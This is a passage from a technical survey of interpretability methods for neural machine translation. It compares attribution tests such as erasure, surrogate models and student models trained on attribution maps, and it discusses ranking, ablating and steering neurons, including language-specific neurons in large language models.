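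Trying every combination of words would avoid this problem, but He and colleagues consider it infeasible, and a rough search may be enough. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) drew random sets of words, tested each set on a text classifier, and kept the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Using about 1,000 passes through the model, this search beat integrated gradients on all five datasets in their main comparison. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, removing the words found by random search lowered the model's confidence by 87 points on average, compared with 34 for integrated gradients.

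Random search is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the most damaging set of words. Attribution has other advantages, such as giving every word a score, but a good erasure result is a weaker reason to use it when random search does better.

### Finding words that the model left out

A translation model sometimes leaves source words untranslated. He et al. expected these words to have low importance, since they should contribute little to the output. They had a Transformer translate 500 Chinese sentences into English. Ten annotators, at least two per sentence, then marked the words it had failed to translate and found 553 of them in 178 sentences.

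The researchers then flagged the least important 5%, 10% or 15% of the words and compared them with the annotators' marks. The table gives the F-measure, also called the F1 score:

| Method | Lowest 5% | Lowest 10% | Lowest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasing one word at a time | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients has a much clearer lead here than in the erasure tests. The result is also more convincing because the researchers did not alter the source sentences to get the answer key. Attention's low score makes sense because a model can attend to a word at some step without translating it, and one large attention weight is enough to keep that word off the list.

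Even so, an F1 of 0.342 is too low for a reliable error detector, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy is not high. Flagging words with low importance can produce false alarms, because some rank low for reasons other than a translation error. In the Chinese-English data, 17.6% of the source words had no counterpart in the translation, and they received below-average importance. A word can also rank low because the model could guess its translation from the prefix.

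### Sentences unlike any in training

Replacing "Gestern" with a zero vector creates an input unlike any that a translation model is trained on. If the translation gets worse, the cause may be the loss of "Gestern" or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues object more specifically that a model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its response depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. But people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

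They measured the problem by removing the same random words from a text in five ways and recording the classifier's accuracy. On film reviews, a BERT classifier was up to 10.45 points less accurate when the words were replaced with zero vectors than with BERT's mask token. The removed words were the same, so the difference came only from the replacements. They recommend using the mask token or blocking all attention to the removed words. Most translation models have no trained mask token, but blocking attention would work in any Transformer.

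Their main remedy is to train the model on ordinary texts together with copies that have most of the words removed. This made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts, but an average of 0.7 points less accurate on complete ones. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. However, the explanations then describe the retrained model, so this does not help explain an existing translation system.

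#### When the test resembles the method

An erasure test can also favour methods that remove words the same way the test does. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of scoring words for text classifiers. One deletes a word and measures the change in the output, while the other replaces the word with BERT's suggestions for that position. The deletion method won when the test deleted words, and the replacement method won when the test replaced them. An earlier paper had used only the replacement test and concluded that replacement was better.

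The masking test by He and colleagues has the same weakness. It masks words by setting them to zero vectors, and their integrated gradients also start from a sentence of zero vectors, so the method measures the effect of moving between the original words and the same values that the test replaces them with. This can matter a great deal, since integrated gradients lost its only lead in Liu and colleagues' tests when they erased words with padding instead of zeros.

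The match cannot explain the whole result for translation, because integrated gradients also performed best with deletion and grammatical replacement. But those tests covered only the Chinese-English Transformer. The results for other languages, for the recurrent model and for single-word erasure all depend on masking with zeros.

### Surrogate models trained on the selected words

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoids unnatural inputs by training new models. (This Li is not the lead author of the work on sentiment classifiers.) At each output step, an attribution method selects the most important source word and the most important prefix word. A surrogate model learns to predict the translation model's top-ranked word from these two words alone. If the selected words determined the translation model's choice, the surrogate should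 predict it well.

The score is the surrogate's perplexity on new sentences:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log Q(\hat y_t \mid W_t)\right)$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the translation model's first choice, $W_t$ is the set of selected words, $Q$ is the surrogate's probability and $N$ is the number of predictions. A perplexity of 5 means the surrogate's uncertainty was about that of a choice among five equally likely words, so lower is better.

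Li and colleagues compared four methods. Prediction difference sets a word's embedding to zero and measures how much the probability of the output word falls. The others are the gradient norm, attention, and gradient × input with its sign but without averaging over noisy copies. They also ran a version of the test without a surrogate, which masks every word except the selected ones and uses the translation model itself. For three large Transformers translating into English, the perplexities were:

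| Method | German, surrogate | German, masked | Chinese, surrogate | Chinese, masked | French, surrogate | French, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.4 | 1,118 | 7.7 | 165 | 4.1 | 1,647 |
| Gradient norm | 15.1 | 2,828 | 16.5 | 435 | 11.8 | 2,810 |
| Attention | 17.0 | 1,862 | 27.3 | 336 | 41.1 | 4,271 |
| Gradient × input | 197.4 | 6,678 | 263.5 | 1,616 | 163.7 | 6,704 |

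With surrogates, the methods ranked in the same order for every language pair. The order also stayed the same for smaller translation models, for three kinds of surrogate, and when the methods selected more words. The very poor result for gradient × input fits the alignment tests, in which the plain version also failed on Transformers.

Prediction difference is a form of single-word erasure, the approach that did worse than integrated gradients in He and colleagues' test. That finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' results. Prediction difference measures the probability of one output word, while He and colleagues ranked words by the BLEU score of the whole translation, a much coarser measure. Li and colleagues also did not test integrated gradients, so their results can't show which of the two methods would have done better.

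The masked version ranks attention above the gradient norm for German and Chinese, although it tests the same attributions. Li and colleagues trust the surrogates more because the masked model's perplexities are so high and its ranking often changed between samples of test sentences. The translation model was not trained to translate a long sentence from only two of its words.

But a surrogate is a different model, so even if the selected words help it predict the output, the translation model may not have used them that way. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to every test that relies on a separately trained evaluation model. Prediction difference also selected words more consistently than the other methods, with 1.62 million distinct combinations of selected words and output word on one dataset, compared with 2.62 million for gradient × input. Consistent selections are easier to learn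 from, whether or not they are faithful. Li and colleagues offer this consistency as a possible reason for the success of prediction difference.

The selection can also reveal the answer. At the first step of the example sentence, the translation model has to choose between "Anna" and "Yesterday". An attribution for "Anna" selects the German "Anna", and the surrogate receives only that word. It can then predict "Anna" with more confidence than the translation model had, because the selection has determined which source word to translate first. A good word aligner would give the surrogate the same advantage without using any information from the translation model.

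The test still differs from word alignment. For Chinese to English, attention had a lower alignment error rate than the gradient norm (42.1 against 49.3) but a higher surrogate perplexity. Surrogates also cover output words that have no counterpart in the source, while alignment tests skip those words. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, nothing in the Chinese source corresponds to "as a result of" in the English sentence. Such words made up 4.7% to 9.2% of the target words in their three hand-aligned test sets.

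### Students that receive whole attribution maps

Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave a student model complete attribution maps instead of selected words. They computed the maps with two teacher models, Marian-MT with about 74 million parameters and the multilingual mBART with 610 million. The student had nearly the same architecture as Marian-MT but was trained from scratch to translate German, French or Arabic into English, using 220,000 sentence pairs per language.

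The researchers fed the maps into the student's attention by combining each attention score with the corresponding number in the map before the softmax turned the scores into weights. They tried adding, multiplying and averaging the two numbers, and replacing the score with the map's number. Multiplication worked best. It weakens a connection when the map's number is close to 0 and leaves it nearly unchanged when the number is close to 1.

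The table gives the student's BLEU scores for German to English with multiplication. In the first three columns, the maps explain the human translation and BLEU measures similarity to it. In the last column, the teacher's own translation takes its place:

| Map | Marian-MT, in the encoder | mBART, in the encoder | Marian-MT, in cross-attention | Marian-MT's own output, in the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
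| None | 25.8 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 59.7 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 66.5 |
| Saliency (gradient norm) | 33.8 | 28.4 | 26.1 | 66.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 66.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 67.3 |
| Gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 28.6 | 70.0 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 25.6 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 24.7 | 74.2 |

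In the encoder, value zeroing and attention helped far more than any gradient method. Results were similar for French and Arabic. Gradient × activation at the encoder's last layer was consistently the best of the gradient methods, and GradientSHAP was the worst. Using the maps in only four of the eight attention heads made little difference.

When the maps came from mBART, most gradient methods barely helped the student in German to English, but with multiplication they raised BLEU by 10 to 14 points for French and Arabic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that gradients become less sharp as they pass through mBART's 12 encoder layers, and the maps were more spread out than those from Marian-MT. mBART's attention gave the last source token a high weight for every output word, so adding the attention map to the student's scores lowered BLEU for German to 25.0. Multiplication still raised it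 to 39.0, apparently because the small weights on other tokens contained useful information.

Most maps made translations worse when used in cross-attention, even though cross-attention, like the maps, links source and target words. The largest gain was for French to English, where integrated gradients raised BLEU from 27.0 to 31.7, while attention maps lowered it to 19.9. Both did much worse for Arabic, seriously harming translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps' columns stop lining up with the words the student produces. If the student produces "Yesterday Anna arrived" but the map was made for "Anna arrived yesterday", the column for "Anna" guides the choice of "Yesterday", and every later column may be wrong too.

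### How much the maps give away

The student receives a map of the correct translation even during testing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores to compare methods, not to measure translation quality. They also describe the maps as a memory from which the student can reconstruct the target.

An attribution map computed from the answer can contain information that the source lacks. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a selection of features based on the true label can predict the label better than all the features can. As an extreme example, suppose the label is a coin toss unrelated to either of two input features. A method that highlights the first feature for heads and the second for tails explains nothing, but anyone who sees which feature is highlighted knows the result.

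In translation, the leaked information could be word order. The German sentence about Anna can be translated as either "Anna arrived yesterday" or "Yesterday Anna arrived". The map's highest score for "Gestern" is in the third column for the first version and in the first column for the second. The student can use this position to copy the human translator's word order, which raises BLEU without making the map a better explanation.

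The maps' success in the encoder also supports this view. Encoder attention links source words with each other, while the map links source words with target words. If the map's columns line up with the source positions, the score of "Gestern" for the third target word, "yesterday", changes how much "Gestern" attends to the third source word, "Anna". The map doesn't measure how those two German words are related, but it gives the encoder information about where the translation of "Gestern" belongs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues find the encoder results counterintuitive and likewise suggest that the encoder makes information about future target words available to the whole sentence.

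Explaining the teacher's own translation removes part of the problem. That translation depends only on the source and the teacher, so its map reflects no human choices. Attention and value zeroing still scored highest, 4 to 5 points above gradient × activation. But the teacher has already chosen the translation's word order and length, and the map still conveys both.

As a check, the researchers tried random maps and nearly diagonal ones, which link each target word to the source word in about the same position. For German to English, the random maps lowered BLEU to 23.0 and the nearly diagonal ones lowered it to 21.6. The gains therefore require informative maps, but this check does not show whether the useful information is about the teacher's reasons or its answer.

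*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a more direct control for explanations written in words. It checks whether a model can guess the answer from the explanation alone. It then measures the benefit of explanations separately for those that reveal the answer and those that do not, and averages the two results. A similar check for translation would train another student on the attribution maps without the source words. In its work with text classifiers, *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) instead withholds explanations during testing, so the student can benefit only from what it learned from them in training.

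### Why attention wins one test and loses the other

He et al. found that integrated gradients performed better than attention, while Nourbakhsh et al. found the opposite by a wide margin. Leakage alone does not explain the difference, because every map in the student test is derived from the answer. Some methods' maps may reveal the answer more clearly than others, and the two tests also require different information.

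An erasure test needs only one number per source word, summed over the whole translation, while the student model needs attributions that show which source word belongs to each output word. When "ladies and" makes "gentlemen" almost certain, the source words get low integrated gradients for "gentlemen", and the column for that word adds little to He and colleagues' sums. Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescale every column to run from 0 to 1, which enlarges small differences that may be noise. A clear link from "Kollegen" to "gentlemen" would help the student more, even if the teacher had hardly used "Kollegen", so in this respect the student test resembles word alignment more than erasure.

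The two groups also measured attention differently. He and colleagues took the largest weight from the last layer, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged over all layers and heads. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing integrated gradients with two different versions of attention.

Attention-like maps may also be easier for the student to use, since it is a Transformer and receives the maps through its attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this by training another Transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce each method's map from the source and the translation. They measured the share of the three highest-scoring source words that it recovered for each output word. Across the eight methods, this share correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. They conclude that the student benefits from maps it can imitate.

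If so, a faithful map with a pattern unusual for a Transformer would get a low score. But noise could also explain the correlation. The Attributor can't predict random noise, so it would also fail on noisy maps, and the alignment tests suggest that the plain gradient is very noisy in Transformers. The results for gradient × activation support this explanation, because the method avoids differentiating through the encoder and was the best gradient method in the encoder tests with both teachers. The eight methods tested did not include SmoothGrad, which greatly reduced the noise in Ding and colleagues' maps.

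The gradient methods may also be at a disadvantage because Nourbakhsh et al. use an L2 norm, which discards signs. A word that opposes the output then looks like one that supports it. He et al. keep the signs, so negative contributions lower a word's total. With the norm, gradient × input and the plain gradient norm also give nearly the same results, at 33.7 and 33.8 BLEU for Marian-MT.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues got worse results when they restored the signs by averaging over the embedding dimensions instead. Their rescaling may explain this. Suppose three source words have scores of −0.4, 0 and 0.6. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become 0, 0.4 and 1. The irrelevant word's score has risen from 0 to 0.4, and multiplication lets the student attend to it. A fair test of signed attributions would need a rescaling that keeps zero at zero.

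Disagreements like this also occur outside translation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares two ways of testing explanations of language models. In one, a judge model sees an explanation and predicts the original model's answer. In the other, a student model learns from the explanations. For attributions put into words with a template, gains in the two tests were weakly or negatively correlated, so a method that helped the judge often did not help the student.

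## Ranking neurons by correlation and ablation

An attribution map explains a single translation. It can show that "kam" contributed to "arrived" in the sentence about Anna, but not which parts of the model matter for translation in general. To find those parts, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record each neuron's activation (its value) at every word, and look for the neurons that good translations depend on. Most of their methods do not use gradients.

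In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) borrowed from image recognition the idea that independently trained networks learn similar things. Training starts from random numbers, so neuron 17 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another. If a neuron behaves almost exactly like some neuron in another model, both probably represent something useful for translation, or at least something easy to learn. Finding such pairs requires several models but no linguistic labels.

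Bau and colleagues trained 18 recurrent models with attention, each on 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents. For each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, they trained three models to translate from English, and they trained three more to reproduce the English input. All 18 models read English, so the same text can be run through every encoder and the activations matched word by word. They studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of each encoder.

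### Four ways to compare models

Write $x_i^m$ for the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over all the words, $x^m$ for the activations of all the model's neurons, and $\rho$ for the correlation coefficient. Two of the rankings compare single neurons:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \big|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\big|, \qquad \mathrm{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\, \max_j \big|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\big|$$

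MaxCorr and MinCorr both find the neuron's best match in each of the other models. MaxCorr keeps the highest of these correlations and MinCorr the lowest. If a neuron's best matches in three other models correlate with it at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, it scores 0.9 on MaxCorr because one model has a very similar neuron, and 0.3 on MinCorr because another has no close match. Both measures use the absolute value of the correlation, since a neuron that is high for past tense carries the same information as one that is low for it.

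The third ranking, LinReg, predicts the neuron from all the neurons of another model at once. It fits a linear regression and ranks neurons by the mean squared error over the $T$ words, with the smallest error first:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(x_i^m(t) - w \cdot x^{m'}(t) - b\big)^2$$

The regression can find information that another model has spread over several neurons. If a neuron equals the difference between two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance in the other model, its correlation with each has a magnitude of only 0.71, but the regression predicts it perfectly.

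SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) allows the information to be spread out in both models. It first compresses each model's activations to the directions that account for 99% of their variance. Then it looks for the weighted sum of activations in one model that correlates best with a weighted sum in the other:

$$\max_{a,\,b}\; \rho\big(a \cdot \tilde x^{m},\; b \cdot \tilde x^{m'}\big)$$

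where $\tilde x$ stands for the compressed activations. The search continues with further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The result is a ranking of directions, each of which can involve every neuron in the layer.

### Switching off the top and the bottom

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen neurons to zero at every source word, and then ran the decoder. In an English-Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. The top neurons also mattered more than the bottom ones for the other language pairs.

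Removing five SVCCA directions lowered the score by 15 points. Removing one direction can change the activations of all 500 neurons, so this does not mean SVCCA is ten times better at finding what matters.

A ranking could also do well in this test just by putting active neurons first, because the decoder cannot learn much from neurons that hardly vary. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), a companion study by many of the same researchers, checked this in a German-English model. It compared a cross-model ranking like MaxCorr with rankings by variance and by distance from the mean. The top 50 neurons overlapped by less than 10%, and ablating neurons in the cross-model order did the most damage.

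Their models had 2,000 encoder neurons. Zeroing the top 50 (2.5% of the total) again lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Agreement between models can therefore be used to find neurons that translation depends on. But this result is for the neurons as a group, so a 15-point loss from zeroing 50 neurons does not mean that each one contributes 0.3 points.

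### What the top neurons represent

Bau and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's variance depends on the word's position in the sentence and how much on which word it is. The table counts the top ten neurons (or directions) in an English-Spanish model for which one of these explains more than half of the variance:

| Ranking | Position | Current word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
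| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| LinReg | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position is a simple quantity that a model can store in a few neurons, so close copies of those neurons appear in every model and MinCorr ranks them high. A word has many properties, and Bau and colleagues suggest that models spread information about them over several neurons. This would explain why the two rankings that combine neurons capture more of it.

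Some neurons represent grammar or punctuation. One neuron in an English-Chinese model detected words inside brackets or quotation marks with an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for the next-best neuron. Another neuron responded to numbers only at the beginning of a sentence, where they usually mark items in a list. Because the method needs no labels, it can find patterns like this that researchers would be unlikely to think of training a classifier for.

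One neuron in an English-Arabic model tended to be positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense verbs, including irregular ones like "held". It also responded weakly to nouns ending in "s", such as "videos", apparently because they resemble verbs. Its best matches in the French models had absolute correlations of up to 0.69, compared with 0.51 for Chinese, which does not usually mark tense, and 0.33 for the models that reproduce English. This suggests that the neuron developed because translation requires tense, not just because English verbs have it.

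### Controlling tense, number and gender

If the model uses such a neuron, changing its activation should change the translation in a predictable way. Bau and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Tag the words of English sentences and their translations for a property such as tense, and link the words with fast-align.
2. For each encoder neuron, use its activation at the source word to predict the tense of the linked target word. Keep the neurons that predict it best.
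3. Set these neurons to a new value at the source word and translate the sentence again.
4. Count a success if the source word now links to an output word with the desired tense.

This procedure relies on labels, unlike the four rankings. The new value is

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average activation for the property the word has now, $\mu_2$ is the average for the desired one, and $\beta$ controls the strength. If a neuron averages −0.2 for past and 0.4 for present, $\beta = -1$ sets it to 0.4, the average for the present. Setting $\beta = -2$ pushes it on to 1.0.

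The best success rates for English to Spanish were:

| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The best setting for tense lowered BLEU by about 2 points. In most of the failures, the verb did not keep its original tense. When the target was the past, 43% of the verbs ended up linked to no clearly tensed word or to several words with different tenses.

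Bau and colleagues think that number and gender are harder to control because the model distributes them over more neurons. The low success rate for gender may also partly reflect a lack of suitable synonyms. A Spanish verb can change its tense with a different ending, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the model has to find another noun. In one example, "cuestiones" ("questions") became "temas" ("topics"), which is masculine. In another, "partes", the parties to an agreement, became "partidos", which usually means political parties.

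Increasing a neuron's value too much also destroys the translation's meaning. As the value of the number neuron increased, "Las partes interesadas" ("The interested parties") first became the correct singular "La parte interesada" and eventually "Gran útil" ("Great useful"), which is singular but nonsense.

The tense result is good evidence that the model uses this neuron, because changing that one neuron usually had the specific effect that its activations predicted. Zeroing 50 neurons shows only that the translation gets worse.

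### Neurons that predict linguistic labels

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by how well they predict labels such as part of speech. They trained a linear classifier on the activations $z_i$ at each word $i$, with the correct label $l_i$, by minimizing

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The matrix $\theta$ contains one weight for each pair of neuron and label. The first penalty pushes most weights to zero, leaving only a few neurons with substantial weights. The second spreads weight across correlated neurons, because otherwise the classifier might place it all on an arbitrary one of them. Neurons with large positive or negative weights rank highest.

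By this measure, month names depend on only a couple of neurons and the end of a sentence on fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each depend on several dozen. One neuron responded most strongly to "August", "July" and "January", but also to "presidential".

They then zeroed neurons in an English-French translation model in the order given by each ranking. Starting with the neurons ranked highest for part of speech or word meaning lowered BLEU less than starting with those ranked highest across models, but more than starting with those that the other models shared least. The neurons most informative about part of speech are therefore not the ones that translation depends on most.

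A model can encode information that a classifier can recover from its activations without using that information to choose its output. For example, a decoder might not use the part-of-speech information in the encoder's activations because the word itself is enough. The BLEU comparison is consistent with this possibility but does not establish it. Translation also requires word order, meaning and other information, so neurons for one property should matter less than a mixture of neurons for all of them, even if the model uses every one. Testing whether the model uses the part-of-speech neurons would require changing them and checking whether the parts of speech in the output change.

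The classifier's accuracy is also weak evidence that the neurons encode grammar. The classifier labelled 93.5% of the English words correctly, but giving each word its most common label gets 91.6% right. It may succeed mostly by recognizing words, so some of the highly ranked neurons may identify particular words rather than grammatical categories.

### What a zero means to the decoder

Zeroing neurons, like erasing input words, can give the decoder values that did not occur in training. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 2 and 3, setting it to zero hides which value it had and also moves it outside its normal range.

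Setting a neuron to zero can also introduce false information. Dalvi and colleagues show a position neuron that is strongly negative at the beginning of a sentence, close to zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero everywhere marks every word as being in the middle of the sentence instead of removing the information about position. Since position neurons rank high across models, some of the 15 to 20 lost BLEU points may come from false information rather than missing information.

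Many researchers now replace an activation with an average, which keeps it within its usual range. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language-neutral average to suppress neurons specific to one language. But an average would not help with the position neuron, because its average is probably also close to its mid-sentence value. A better test would be to give each word the activation of another word chosen at random, because the values would be realistic but would no longer match the words.

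Redundancy causes the opposite error, making neurons look less important than they are, as it does for the words in "zwei Katzen". Dalvi and colleagues found a great deal of redundancy when they gave the part-of-speech classifier only a tenth of the neurons. The table shows its accuracy for English, once with the original weights and once after retraining on the remaining neurons:

| Neurons kept | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
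|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Even the neurons ranked least useful to the classifier contained enough information for 80.6% accuracy. A neuron can therefore contain the information and still rank low because the classifier could get it more easily from other neurons.

### Shifting neurons instead of erasing them

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the neurons that a classifier ranks highly. They studied properties such as tense, number and gender in M-BERT, a multilingual model that predicts words but does not translate.

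They compared three rankings. One was the linear classifier of Dalvi and colleagues, in a slightly modified form. The second used a classifier that assumes each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution. The third, Probeless, needs no classifier. It averages the activations of all words with the same label and ranks each neuron by how far these averages differ:

$$r = \sum_{z,\, z'} \big| q(z) - q(z') \big|$$

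Here $q(z)$ is the average vector of the words with label $z$, such as "feminine".

Their first criticism is that a ranking is usually judged by the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the top neurons, and this accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as that of the ranking. For some combinations of language, property and layer, the normal-distribution classifier did better with randomly chosen neurons than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons. It was also more prone to memorizing the labels of individual words.

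The second criticism concerns whether the model uses the highly ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons at every word that has the property and checked whether M-BERT's prediction for the word changed. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without any effect. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Starting with the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes worked better than starting with the highest.

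They then shifted the activations towards the other label instead:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\,\big(q_k(z') - q_k(z)\big)$$

For each neuron $k$ in the chosen set, the activation $h_k$ moves from the average of the current label $z$ towards that of the new label $z'$. The coefficient $\alpha_k$ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and declines to 0 for the last. With the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest for Spanish gender in layer 2, the results were:

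| Change to the 50 neurons | Prediction changed | Same word with the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shifted | 49% | 37% |

Shifting these neurons changes the gender in over a third of cases, although anyone relying on ablation would conclude that they do not matter.

Part of the contrast comes from the size of the change. If a neuron averages 0.1 for masculine words and 0.3 for feminine ones, zeroing it moves a typical masculine value by 0.1, while shifting it with a coefficient of 8 moves that value by 1.6, far past the feminine average. Shifting can therefore produce activations that never occur in normal use. But a large disturbance alone would hardly explain why most of the changed predictions kept the word and switched its gender.

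Of the three ranking methods, the normal-distribution classifier chose the best small sets of neurons for predicting labels, but shifting its neurons generally had the weakest effect. Probeless usually came last in prediction but had the strongest effect in most of the shifting tests. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information neurons encode overlaps with the information the model uses, but is not the same. Probeless's advantage in the shifting tests is less convincing than this conclusion, because Probeless ranks neurons by the same differences that determine how far each neuron moves, so its top neurons get the largest shifts.

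The harmless ablations are consistent with the large BLEU losses in translation. Antverg and Belinkov left the word visible in the input, so M-BERT only had to reproduce it, and they changed only the words that had the property being studied. Bau and colleagues zeroed neurons at every source word in the encoder's top layer, where the decoder gets its information about the sentence.

### Neurons for languages

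Recent studies of large language models mostly look for neurons that belong to a language. The usual ranking, LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is again based on correlation. It measures how often a neuron in a feed-forward layer is active in each language. After rescaling these frequencies to add up to one, it computes their entropy:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

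If a neuron is active on 60% of German words and 2% of both English and French words, the rescaled values are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.28. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. The researcher excludes neurons that are rarely active in any language, then classifies those with the lowest entropy as language-specific.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tested what these neurons do in translation from English. While the model translated, they set the target language's neurons to the highest level reached in any sample sentence in that language. One prompt named the target language and the other only said "the target language". These are three of the results, in BLEU before and after the change:

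| Model and target language | Language named | Language not named |
|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 30.5 → 29.1 | 0.3 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Turkish | 23.6 → 28.3 | 0.7 → 26.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Turkish | 32.7 → 26.7 | 0.2 → 4.6 |

Amplifying these neurons can largely replace a missing instruction to write in the target language, but when the prompt already names the language, it often makes the translation slightly worse. The neurons seem to control which language the model writes in more than how well it translates. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar division among attention heads, with separate small sets for producing the target language and for preserving the meaning.

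As in M-BERT, the results depend on how the neurons are changed. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer simple questions in a different language from the question. They switched off the neurons of the question's language and activated those of the desired one. They counted any answer in the desired language as a success, even if it made no sense. Adding the desired language's average activation to the existing value succeeded in 55% of cases, compared with 43% for replacing the value. They suggest that adding preserves more of the context.

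The same paper reports gains of up to 10% in translation scores. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found no significant improvement from activating or fine-tuning such neurons, but it tested reasoning and question answering, where writing in the right language is less of a problem.

Switching the neurons off gives a less consistent picture. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, zeroed neurons in LLaMA2-7B and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in three languages. They compared LAPE with their own ranking, which uses relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. In each column, the zeroed neurons are those chosen for the language of the questions:

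| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Chosen by CRANE | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Removing the LAPE neurons did less damage than removing random ones, so being active mainly in one language does not make a neuron necessary for understanding that language. CRANE found neurons that matter much more for English and Vietnamese, but removing its Chinese neurons also did less damage than removing random ones. Its neurons were not very specific to one language either, since zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score to 35.2%, almost as far as zeroing the English ones did.

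Multiple-choice questions may also be the wrong test for neurons that control the output language, because the model can answer them without writing any Vietnamese. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that when a model gave free-form answers, switching off 1,000 neurons sometimes made it reply in a related language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese, while still answering the question.

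A model's performance in a language also depends on neurons that the language shares with others. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), switching off both the language-specific and the shared neurons harmed performance in that language more than switching off the language-specific ones alone.

Parts of a model can be essential for translation without being specialized in it. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of ten attention heads with its average in two 8-billion-parameter language models. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they did this to random heads in the same layers. But the models also became worse at telling right from wrong answers to questions in a single language, which requires no translation. The effect on a grammar test was smaller. Finding the ten heads by ablation would have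 taken a separate run for every head and example, so Brinton and colleagues estimated each head's effect from gradients.

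## Gradient scores for neurons and attention heads

Gradients from a single backward pass can estimate the effect of ablating each neuron and attention head individually. The backward pass from an output word to the source embeddings also computes the derivative of the target score $S$ with respect to the output of each neuron and head.

Let $h_k$ be the activation of neuron $k$. By the first-order Taylor expansion, setting it to zero lowers the target score by about

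$$S(h) - S(h \text{ with } h_k = 0) \;\approx\; h_k\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_k}$$

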